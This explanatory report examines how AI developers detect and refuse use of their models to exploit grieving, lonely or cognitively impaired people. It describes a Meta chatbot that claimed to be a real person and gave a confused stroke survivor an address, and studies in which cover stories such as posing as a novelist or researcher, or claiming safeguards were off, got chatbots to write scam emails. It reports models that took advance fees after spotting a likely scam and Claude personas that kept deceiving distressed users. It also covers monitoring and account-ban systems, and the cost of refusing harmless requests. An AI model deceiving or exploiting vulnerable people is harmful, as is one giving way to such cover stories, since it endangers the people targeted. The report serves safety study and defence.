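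These rules apply to OpenAI's own advertisements. If a customer builds a companion chatbot on OpenAI's API and programs it to sell gifts to grieving users, the advertising policy doesn't apply, even though similar messages about funerals and loneliness reach OpenAI's computers. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that software can recognise grief in conversations where its own advertisements appear but not in a customer's chatbot. It could fairly answer that detecting grief wouldn't be enough, because a charity's bereavement chatbot would contain more grief than almost any other service. The developer would also have to look at what the chatbot was asking users to do.

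### The Meta chatbot and Thongbue Wongbandue

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey known as Bue. He had never fully recovered from a stroke several years earlier, and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife had arranged a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

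Bue had been talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta created as an older-sister character. His family gave Reuters the transcript, which was about a thousand words long. Bue's messages were often garbled. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke, that he was confused, and that he liked the chatbot. It flirted with him, said its feelings for him were more than sisterly, and repeatedly assured him that it was a real person. It invited him to visit and gave him a New York address and a door code. A notice at the top of the chat warned that the messages were AI-generated, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

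In March 2025 Bue packed a suitcase and set out in the evening to catch a train to New York. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later. He was there because he believed a woman was waiting for him, though the chatbot didn't directly cause the fall.

Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it let chatbots start romantic conversations and tell users they were real. It did say that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and didn't claim to be her. Jenner, a model and television personality, had helped launch an earlier version of the character. Reuters had also obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which permitted romantic role-play with adults and did not require chatbots to give users accurate information. After Reuters asked about passages that allowed romantic conversations with children, Meta removed them and called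 them erroneous, but it left the permission for adults in place.

Meta's view of this conversation was about as complete as a developer's can be. It had made the model, written the character and run the messaging service, and it had every word of Bue's replies. He had disclosed his stroke and his confusion, so nobody needed to infer an illness from his spelling. Meta couldn't see the fall, but it could have seen the invitation and the address before he left home. Software could have flagged both without assessing Bue's mental state, because a chatbot shouldn't tell any user that it has a flat in New York.

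This is one death, and it involved no customer, list or sale, but it is strong evidence that a developer's access to the text of a conversation doesn't protect anyone by itself. Meta's standards allowed much of what the chatbot did, so even perfect enforcement could have let most of the conversation through.

### Where a developer could detect exploitation

A developer has the best chance of detecting the targeting of vulnerable people when it happens through a chatbot, whether in the developer's own app or in a service built on its API under ordinary terms. The developer receives the instructions, the sales pitch and the vulnerable person's replies together, and can usually compare several weeks of them. It has the next-best chance with agents that it hosts, because the customer's searches can show who is being selected and why.

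When a customer uses the API to write letters and phone scripts, the developer can catch fraud if the customer describes it or makes a suspicious series of requests within the retention period. The developer is unlikely to catch a customer who asks only for sympathetic wording and reveals nothing else. Under zero retention, the developer can still check each request, and the newer systems could also detect patterns across requests, provided that the warning goes to someone other than the customer committing the fraud. How well a model can judge such requests is a separate question.

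On Bedrock, and with the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, only the cloud company can in principle detect misuse. When an open-weight model runs on a private machine, nobody who handles the text except the sender can detect it. A careful fraudster can choose among these routes and will prefer the ones where nobody keeps a record. A developer is best placed to catch careless criminals and, perhaps more usefully, businesses that don't think they have anything to hide, such as a companion service that openly instructs the model in its system prompt to keep lonely customers paying.

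## What a model can and cannot refuse

When a customer asks for fifty letters to recently widowed homeowners, software accepts or refuses the request within seconds, usually without review by anyone at the developer. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual steps in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025). Filters check the request, the model answers or declines, and more filters check the answer before the user sees it.

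### How refusal works

A filter is often a smaller model that compares a text with a written policy. *GrandGuard* (2026), a project on the safety of chatbots for older people, includes a strict filter that marks a prompt as unsafe if it implies a possible scam without clearly warning against it, whatever else the prompt asks for. The policy exempts text that teaches people about scams or helps a user work out whether an offer is a scam, so a widow could paste in a suspicious letter and ask about it. But if she asked how to wire money to a grandson who had just phoned to say he was in trouble, the filter would probably block her request, even if the caller really was her grandson.

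A model learns to refuse from examples rather than from a list of rules. The examples include harmless requests, so that the model keeps answering those, and it then has to generalise to requests it has never seen. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Reuters that this is more like training a dog than writing a rule book. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. xAI's chatbot Grok refused to write an email that would talk older people out of their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat.

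Developers have also moved away from having models simply comply or refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "safe completions", which are responses whose content follows the company's safety policies, whether or not the model refuses. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns early, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting. If someone asks for a letter about an unclaimed inheritance, a model trained in these ways might explain how executors trace heirs, or ask whose estate it is.

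### The argument from identical text

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main argument against relying on such safeguards in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that a phishing email is itself an ordinary email, and that the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model is not given. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would also stop honest marketing.

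By this argument, the model must treat the charity and the fraudster alike when they send the same request for grief letters, because the harm depends on facts outside the text and the model receives only the text. A filter that blocks the request 30% of the time will block 30% of the charity's letters as well as 30% of the fraudster's.

Grok wrote an email for Reuters that invited older people to join the mission of the Silver Hearts Foundation, which it said offered them care and companionship, and to read more about it. The foundation didn't exist, but a real charity could have sent the same email word for word.

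If a fraudster asks a model only for condolences, the text itself is harmless, but a letter from a government office he has no connection with is false as written. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek all wrote fake demands from the US tax agency for Reuters. Few honest customers need such a letter. The main exception is companies that test their own staff with fake scams, and the security firm Proofpoint has studied millions of those test emails from a single year. These companies can prove their identity to a developer, so a model could refuse to impersonate officials for anyone else and inconvenience few honest customers. This still wouldn't stop a fraudster who adds the false claim himself.

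Models are less often limited to the text of a request than they were in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. Another safeguard combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. OpenAI describes the first safeguard as applying to requests with both harmless and dangerous uses, and it tested the second on conversations about self-harm and violence. Either could in principle help prevent fraud, but a fraudster with a new account has no history to flag.

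Instead of refusing or serving everyone, a model can also ask the sender who he is and what he wants the widow to do next. Even if he lies, the model can use his answer. If he says he runs a free grief group, the model can write in the letter that the group is free and that nobody will ask the reader for money. This doesn't hurt a real free group, but a fraudster has to remove the sentence before he can ask for his fee. That is easy if he edits every letter, but harder if he has automated the whole mailing.

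Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in training models to refuse. They accept that some material, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think a developer may reasonably ban all nude images because some would be made without consent, while a ban on all emails would be hard to justify. A ban on letters to the bereaved would be closer to the email ban, because funeral directors, pension offices and friends all write them. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

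The essay's preferred defence against phishing is software that scans incoming email and blocks known bad links. This is sensible for email, but nothing scans a posted letter, and people over 80 lose the most money to fraud over the phone. If models aren't expected to refuse requests for scam letters and phone scripts, there may be no other safeguard.

### Scam messages aimed at older people

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) measured how often models comply with requests for scam messages. They sent the same 40 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. In ten requests they asked openly for a scam, in ten they claimed a respectable purpose such as research, in ten they asked for the sort of message that fraudsters send without mentioning a crime, and in ten they told the model that its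 safeguards were off. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the 240 responses, counting a scam message as compliance even if it came with a warning that it was for education only.

Claude and GPT-5 complied least. Each of the other four models complied with at least seven of the ten requests in one or more categories. With so few requests per category, small differences between models don't mean much. The requests that mention no crime are also hard to score, because some could come from an honest relative or carer, and refusing them all would deny those people help.

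The researchers then tested emails on 108 older volunteers from a large seniors' community and a computer club in California. Reuters reporters had used five chatbots to write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received between one and three. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. The paper counts 268 emails in all, so about 4.5% of them worked.

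| Chatbot that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

The table doesn't show which chatbot deceives best, because the emails used different stories and the numbers are small. Overall, 12 of 108 people clicked, but the true rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%.

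The study doesn't describe any comparison with emails written by people, so it can't show that AI made these scams more effective. It doesn't describe a younger group either, so it can't show that older people were easier to fool. Reuters mentions for comparison that 5.8% of Proofpoint's test emails to employees succeeded. That figure is a share of emails, and the matching figure for the older volunteers is 4.5%, not 11%. On this rough comparison, the older volunteers did slightly better than the employees.

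The study shows that someone with no special skill could get usable scam emails from mainstream chatbots in 2025, and that some older people clicked on them. It measured clicks, not payments, and the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. It did not measure anyone's memory or ask who had recently lost a spouse. Members of a computer club may also be unusually alert, so the results are weak evidence about the people least able to protect themselves.

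*AI Voice Phishing Performs on Par With Human Scammers*, a later study led by Heiding, tested six AI voice models on 4,100 people, and up to 36% would or might have fallen for the scam. The study also included human callers, who did about as well as the AI but cost far more.

### What the reporters found

Reuters tested six chatbots by hand: Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They mostly refused when a reporter made the fraud plain, but all of them complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story, such as a claim to be a phishing researcher or a novelist.

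The chatbots' refusals were also inconsistent. Gemini refused to help one journalist who claimed to be studying phishing, but on the same day helped another who told it much the same thing. ChatGPT and Meta AI refused a supposed novelist, then agreed minutes later in new chats. Claude and Gemini consistently refused the novelist's requests. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, at first declined to write deceptive emails to older people and called the idea a scam. After a polite second request, it wrote three "ethical, persuasive fundraising" emails for a fictional charity, with places to insert links. An honest fundraiser could arguably have used these emails, and only the reporter knew that the charity did not exist, so the result may not show a failure of training.

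Besides helping with the writing, four of the chatbots gave detailed advice on running a fraud campaign, and DeepSeek suggested a way to delay victims' discovery of the fraud. Honest mailings don't need that advice, so a developer could train a model to refuse to give it without much harm to anyone else. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters showed it the results, but wouldn't describe the changes.

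Three men forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, rehearse roles and answer victims' questions. A model has almost no reason to refuse a request to translate "I'm sorry about your husband".

### A delivery-fee scam on current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the tests with older people on the models of late 2026. The closest experiment is in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), which involved no human participants. Megan Squire, of the security company F-Secure, told ten models to offer free garden furniture online and get the buyer to pay a delivery fee in advance. This imitates a scam in which the furniture never arrives. The instructions didn't call it a scam or use any trick to get round the models' training.

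The same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from a trusting one who saw nothing odd in the fee to a guarded one who wouldn't send money to a stranger without some sign of a real, traceable person. Each model played 120 conversations, 30 with each character. Across all the models, the buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations.

| Model | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance | Trusting buyers who paid | Guarded buyers who paid |
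|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 | 17% | 0% |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 | 63% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 12 | 89 | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 92 | 97% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 | 90% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 10 | 102 | 100% | 40% |
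| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 | 97% | 50% |

In the remaining conversations the buyer walked away or the two sides settled nothing.

Grok wrote the fake charity email in 2025, and a newer version refused every time here. The tasks differ, but the change suggests that a developer can make a model much stricter within about a year. Claude Opus usually did better than refuse, by letting the buyer pay when the furniture arrived. Payment on delivery costs an honest seller very little and gives a thief nothing, so the model doesn't have to tell them apart or choose between refusing everyone and helping everyone.

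The results for Claude Sonnet and GPT are more worrying for anyone with dementia, because these models protected only the buyers who were already protecting themselves. Both agreed to payment on delivery almost every time a cautious buyer insisted on it, but took money in advance from nearly all the trusting buyers. Claude Opus took advance payment from 17% of trusting buyers and 47% of cautious ones. It sometimes offered cautious buyers the option of paying half in advance, and treated this as a favour to them.

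Recognising a scam didn't always stop a model either. In 472 conversations the seller's messages or written reasoning identified a possible scam, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid. In one, Claude Sonnet's reasoning included "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture or van. Squire concludes that models should ask what the other person stands to lose, as well as whether they are being honest. That would also be a good rule for a companion chatbot.

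These percentages don't predict how real people would behave. The buyers were models that Squire had told to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. Because each model played both parts, a high score may reflect a gullible buyer as much as a ruthless seller. The experiment also covers only one scam, in English.

### Whether refusal is worth its cost

One reply to the argument from identical text is that refusal doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) support this reply in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they put a series of requests about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives to 14 models, and graded 20,088 responses. Of these, 88.5% were refusals or contained only generic information, and 5.6% contained material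 ready to use. For models altered to remove their safeguards, the share with ready-to-use material was 22.5%. Models gave more help when a job was split into innocent-sounding requests, but they still rarely gave much.

This finding can be consistent with the delivery-fee experiment because the two studies measured different things. Mai and colleagues mainly asked 2025 models for information and materials, much of which a criminal could find or write without AI. Squire had newer models hold the conversation, which is the part that takes up a criminal's time.

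Refusal is also more effective against fraud by conversation than fraud by letter. Suppose a model randomly refuses nine in ten fraudulent requests. A fraudster who asks for a letter seven times has a better than even chance of getting one, which he can then send to thousands of people. But if he wants the model to talk to each victim, it has to comply every time, and the same refusal rate would end nine in ten conversations.

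A scammer whose request is refused can switch to a more willing model. Squire reached all ten models through one service, OpenRouter, where moving from Grok to Kimi takes little more than changing a name in the settings. Switching from Claude Opus to DeepSeek would also save him money, since the running cost for each successful payment was about 13 cents with Opus and under half a cent with DeepSeek. He could also run an open-weight model himself. So refusal by one developer mostly stops people who are careless, impulsive or unwilling to look for another tool. There are probably many of them, but no study here measured how many people give up after a refusal.

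Commercial pressure discourages developers from making their models strict. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. Honest users, too, will leave if a model refuses them too often.

Refusing more often doesn't reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they helped with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused about 41% of harmless requests and complied with about 12% of harmful ones. Models like this seem to react to alarming words without working out what the user wants. Here, those words might be "widow", "over 75" and "savings", which a charity or a pensions adviser can hardly avoid.

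Better training can reduce both mistakes, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic describes similar results for Claude Opus 5 on single requests. But these gains come from interpreting requests more accurately, which doesn't help when a harmful request and a harmless one are identical.

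Developers accept refusing many harmless requests where they think a single misuse could be disastrous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the firm Vals AI. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, knowing that its filters would block some harmless work. The same approach would do more harm than good for letters to bereaved people. A fraudster who is refused can write the letter himself in an hour, but a small charity might give up on the tool, and some bereaved people would then never hear about its free group.

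A better policy would be to refuse impersonation, invented debts and advice on hiding a fraud, and to write the ordinary letters truthfully. In the annuity seller's letter, the model could include the charge for early withdrawal and the period in which the widow can cancel. The seller might delete both details before posting the letter, but if the draft survived, it would be good evidence that he knew what she needed to be told.

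## How usage policies are enforced and abusive accounts found

When a model refuses a fraudster's request, he can ask again. To stop him, the developer has to restrict or close his account, which its usage policy gives it the contractual right to do. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that developers usually list forbidden uses and reserve the right to punish customers who ignore the list, for example by limiting how many queries they can send or by banning them. Developers also use the list to decide what to filter from a model's training data and what to train it to refuse.

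### What the policies forbid

Anthropic bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, "including based on age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation". Its examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection. These three grounds match those in the EU's AI Act, but "including" leaves Anthropic's list open. A customer who exploits a healthy 45-year-old's grief could therefore break Anthropic's policy, although the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't cover grief. Unlike an EU regulator, Anthropic also doesn't have to show significant harm.

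The policy doesn't define "abusive", and what the word adds to "deceptive" is less clear. If the annuity seller truthfully explains the withdrawal charge to a widow who can't follow him, he hasn't deceived her. But the example of predatory lending suggests that a customer can break the policy even if his product is lawful and he describes it accurately. The policy states that its rules don't exclude any whole industry, so selling annuities or funeral plans to older people is not in itself a breach.

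A separate rule affects the annuity seller more directly. If a customer uses Claude to recommend a specific annuity to a specific person, a qualified person must review the recommendation first, and the buyer must be told clearly that AI helped produce it. A seller whose agent emails personal recommendations to 400 widows without review would break this rule, but one who uses Claude to draft a general letter would not. The rule protects buyers less than it seems to, because the qualified reviewer can apparently be the salesman who earns a commission on the sale.

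OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to use its services "to exploit people's vulnerabilities". They don't list the kinds of vulnerability they cover or define any of these words. The ban therefore covers grief and loneliness as well as dementia, but gives an honest salesman little idea of where persuasion becomes exploitation. OpenAI also forbids using its models to infer sensitive attributes of individuals, so a seller may not ask the model to read his customers' emails and mark the people who seem confused. Read literally, the rule would also stop a bank from doing this to protect its customers, unless OpenAI granted it an exception, as it does for particular partners.

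Meta's 2024 policy for its open-weight Llama 3.1 models bans fraud and the unlawful inference of people's health information, but doesn't mention exploiting vulnerabilities. Enforcement differs more, because the penalties that Stanford CRFM lists all apply to accounts, and someone who runs Llama on their own computer doesn't have an account with Meta. Meta could still sue them for breaking the licence if it found out.

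Anthropic and OpenAI give children more specific protection than impaired adults. Anthropic requires organisations whose products let minors talk to Claude to follow additional guidelines, and OpenAI's policy has a section on young people. Neither company's policy has an equivalent for products that serve people with dementia or another cognitive impairment. A company could sell a companion chatbot to care homes and face only the general rules. Anthropic requires the company to tell users that they are talking to AI, but one notice at the start of each session is enough, even for residents with dementia.

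One reason for the difference may be that cognitive impairment is harder to establish than age. But the guidelines for minors apply to products, and a company that advertises to dementia care homes has already made clear whom its product is for. A developer could require such a product to repeat the notice, or to involve a relative before taking payment, without determining which users are impaired.

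### When the wording appeared

Anthropic barred exploiting people "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" in the usage policy that took effect on June 6, 2024. The wording comes from the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic adopted it about eight months before the Act's ban applied. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* announced both the revised policy and the availability of its Claude app in the EU.

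The current version dates from November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. By that version, "due to" had become "including based on", so the list of grounds was no longer exhaustive. Other wording had become less specific, with no mention of the payday loans or deceptive business models using high-pressure sales tactics that the 2024 policy named.

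Anthropic has also lowered its threshold for acting. In 2024 it said it might restrict or close an account if it learned of a violation. Now it may act if it suspects one, and the mildest penalty is a warning. The lower threshold suits grief letters, because the evidence a developer usually has about one may justify suspicion but rarely proves a violation.

OpenAI's wording is harder to date. Its changelog lists a clarification of "prohibitions under applicable laws" on January 29, 2025, four days before the EU's ban began to apply. On a help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI tells customers not to exploit vulnerabilities based on age, disability or social situation. The phrase about exploiting people's vulnerabilities was in the main policy by October 3, 2025, the print date on a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* now hosted by the software company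 Databricks.

An older change matters more for detection. According to the same list, businesses had to wait for OpenAI's approval of applications they built on its models until October 2022, and had to register them until that November. OpenAI then replaced registration with a mixture of automated and manual monitoring, so it now has to work out from customers' traffic what they once had to declare. The current policy requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for an ordinary letter-writing app.

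### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company enforces its rules. If a fraudster uses Claude to write to widows about a false inheritance, several filters called *classifiers* may check the conversation as it happens, each for one kind of violation. If a classifier flags possible spam, for example, the software can add an instruction to the system prompt that steers Claude away from writing it. In a few kinds of case, the software can stop the answer altogether.

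A fraudster's requests may not look bad enough individually to raise concern. Anthropic has a method called hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then examines an account's summaries together. For a fraudster's account, these might include "condolence letter", "reply to a widow with doubts", "notice from a law firm" and "phone script about a second fee". The company described using this method against hacking and the misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. It would suit fraud just as well, wherever the developer has the text to summarise.

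Investigators then look for related accounts, since organised fraud seldom relies on a single account. These accounts may share a payment card or an internet address, or send almost identical prompts. Anthropic compares each account's activity with typical use, looking for signs such as a sudden spike, and checks its own records against outside reports of abuse. Its staff also watch social media, messaging services and hacker forums.

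People review only some of the results. Anthropic explained in an early statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, that rules and thresholds trigger automatic action, while staff audit the software and decide difficult cases. Staff could hardly review every case at the current scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The page's January edition listed 1.45 million for the previous six months.

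Much of that eightfold rise may come from resellers, who create accounts by the thousand to supply Claude to countries Anthropic doesn't support. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the grounds for a ban. The total isn't broken down by reason, so the number of fraudsters may not have risen eightfold.

The company publishes far more detail about child abuse material. In the same six months, it made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material, 12,614 of which came from software that matches uploaded images against known ones. Similar matching could not work for letters to widows, because a harmful letter may be identical to a harmless one and a model can word each letter differently.

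The developer can then warn the customer, slow or suspend the account, or close it, though a banned customer may return. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an operator who gave biology researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but he returned within days. A scam network with money for new phone numbers and payment cards could presumably do the same.

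Developers also pass what they find to other companies and the police. A phone number or web address that is of little use to a developer may let a messaging service close hundreds of accounts, and the police can arrest the people responsible.

The process is more complicated when the fraudster uses another company's letter-writing app. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises such companies to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. It also suggests sending Anthropic a scrambled code for each user, though this is optional, as it is at OpenAI. Without these codes, Anthropic may have to either ask the app's owner to find the fraudster or cut off everyone who uses the app.

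### How developers found recent scam networks

The companies' threat reports show what this process catches. The table covers four networks that OpenAI reported and one that Anthropic reported.

| Network and date of report | People targeted | Evidence the developer describes | Part that victims' vulnerability played in finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf romance scam, February 2025 | American men in their 40s in medical professions | Accounts writing and translating comments for the same scam | None mentioned |
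| "Date Bait", February 2026 | Young Indonesian men interested in luxury | Scammers' internal reports on their victims | None mentioned |
| "False Witness", February 2026 | People who had already lost money to fraud | Fake law firms and forged documents | None mentioned, though the scam relied on it |
| Poipet network, July 2026 | Hundreds of people, with no shared trait given | A lead from WhatsApp, then the accounts' activity | None mentioned |
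| Dating apps, September 2026 | At least 25,000 app users | Instructions to the chatbots, app code and links to resellers | None mentioned, though some users disclosed serious illness |

The network based around Poipet, a Cambodian border city, is the only one for which the developer names what started its investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers were messaging some of their targets. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams at the same time, and posed as the police to demand fines. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared further signs of the operation with other companies and the authorities.

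Scammers may choose targets for reasons that have little to do with vulnerability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts that wrote and translated comments for a "pig butchering" network, in which scammers build a romance before stealing the victim's money. The scammers often replied to men in medical professions who had posted about golf. Such men are more likely than most to have savings. Some may have been lonely, but the scammers seem to have chosen them by job and hobby.

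OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the Date Bait scam from beginning to end. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating agency, using keywords such as "yachts" and "fine dining". A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent men to Telegram, where "mentors" pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers also used ChatGPT to run the business. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. ChatGPT produced daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, meaning the amount the scammers planned to take in a final payment.

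The fraudsters' administrative requests were far more incriminating than their love letters. A careful fraudster would never type such requests, but people in a busy office do. The requests identified the crime without revealing anything about the victims' state of mind. A developer looking for people who prey on dementia patients might likewise learn more from a sales team's bonus spreadsheet than from its letters.

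False Witness is the operation most relevant to vulnerable people. The scammers invented at least six law firms that offered to recover money lost in earlier frauds for an upfront fee. They mostly asked ChatGPT for translations, often into "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make a fake New York bar membership card and bogus confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from asking anyone else for help. According to OpenAI, the FBI has warned that the operation targets vulnerable people, particularly the elderly, and exploits their distress and their wish to get their money back quickly.

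OpenAI cites this warning to show the scam's impact, not to explain how it was found. It judged the firms fraudulent because they had no bar licences and gave street addresses that didn't seem to exist. Those are good tests because an investigator can check them without knowing whether any victim is old or upset. The confidentiality agreements point more directly to exploitation, since they were meant to keep people from getting a second opinion. Honest businesses use such agreements too, but seldom to stop customers from discussing a fee with their family.

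The dating apps are the hardest case for detection. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people across over 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, they sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. The apps charged users for messages and matches beyond an allowance. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

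According to Anthropic, the system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange investigators sampled. In a few, a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude sometimes recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still replied as the invented lover, much as the sellers in Squire's experiment took money after identifying a possible scam.

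Yet the studio had also instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, so the instruction was a warning sign. It wasn't proof, because the disclosure can appear elsewhere in the app, where Anthropic wouldn't see it through the model, and an honest role-play service might tell its characters to stay in role. But Anthropic could have downloaded the app to check. Such an instruction is also much easier to find than a lonely user, because it appears in the system prompt and the same few prompts may serve thousands of people.

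Anthropic doesn't say what first led it to the studio. Nearly all the accounts came through Chinese reseller networks, which Anthropic often disrupts with broader checks for account abuse. If those checks exposed this operation, the deception ended partly because the studio got its accounts from resellers. A studio in a supported country with a valid credit card might have lasted longer. Anthropic told Apple and Google which publishers were behind the apps, and told other AI developers how the studio had used their models.

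All five networks practised outright deception, unlike the annuity seller, who has a licence and a lawful product but exploits a buyer's confusion. This may partly reflect what companies choose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, and a developer might close a predatory insurance agency's account without telling anybody. Still, the published cases give no evidence that either company has identified an abusive customer by noticing that its targets were vulnerable.

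### Why false alarms outnumber abusers

Abusive customers are hard to find mainly because they are rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who exploit vulnerable recipients. Its detector flags 95% of these abusers and 1% of everyone else. A second, more careful review upholds the flags on 90% of the flagged abusers and 2% of the flagged honest customers.

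| Stage | Abusers | Honest customers | Share who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second review | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

The detector alone is wrong about more than 99 of every 100 accounts it flags. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person. The review removes most of the false flags, but a developer that banned all 286 remaining accounts would still ban more than two honest customers for every abuser and would miss another 14 abusers.

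Software that looks for the exploitation of grief will mostly flag people who write about grief, so the 200 honest customers would mostly be organisations such as hospices, funeral directors and the charity with its free groups. A bereavement charity's chance of a false alarm could be far above 1%, while a recipe app might have almost none.

The second review may also be less accurate than in the example. A reviewer who reads only the flagged text may find the charity's letter suspicious for the same reason the detector flagged it. The reviewer would probably need new information, such as the charity's website or a record of complaints, to discard 98% of the false alarms.

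Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but under 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate is almost certainly higher than 0.4%, since some wrongly banned users, such as a small charity, might switch to another model without appealing. Applying the 11% rate to all bans would give about 1.2 million mistakes, but that is probably too high because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. These figures also cover every kind of ban, and software may make many more errors when detecting the exploitation of grief than when detecting stolen credit cards.

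### What would improve the odds

Developers could improve on this by asking customers whom they intend to reach, as OpenAI could when it still registered applications. Suppose 50,000 of the million accounts say they write to older or bereaved people, and 80 of the 100 abusers are among them. The same detector and review, applied only to those accounts, would leave about 68 abusers and 10 honest customers flagged. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged accounts would be abusive, compared with three in ten before.

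If a fraudster says that he sells garden furniture but his account then produces letters about inheritances, the mismatch is a warning sign, and the developer could close the account for the false statement without having to prove exploitation. The annuity seller would be more likely to answer truthfully, because he doesn't think he is doing anything wrong.

Linking accounts would help against organised crime, but not against a lone predator whose account has no links to others. If the 100 abusive accounts belonged to five networks of 20, the developer could use a stricter detector that catches only half of them but wrongly flags just one honest account in 10,000. It would flag about 50 abusive accounts and 100 honest ones, instead of 95 and 9,999. Unless the detector missed a whole network for the same reason, it would find some accounts from each, and investigators could trace the rest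 through shared cards or addresses.

Reports from victims would add information that the text lacks. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways of finding violations in the services it covers: the company's own detection and reports from users. But when a fraudster uses a model to write letters, the fraudster is the user. A widow who receives one has no account from which to report it, and she doesn't know which model wrote it.

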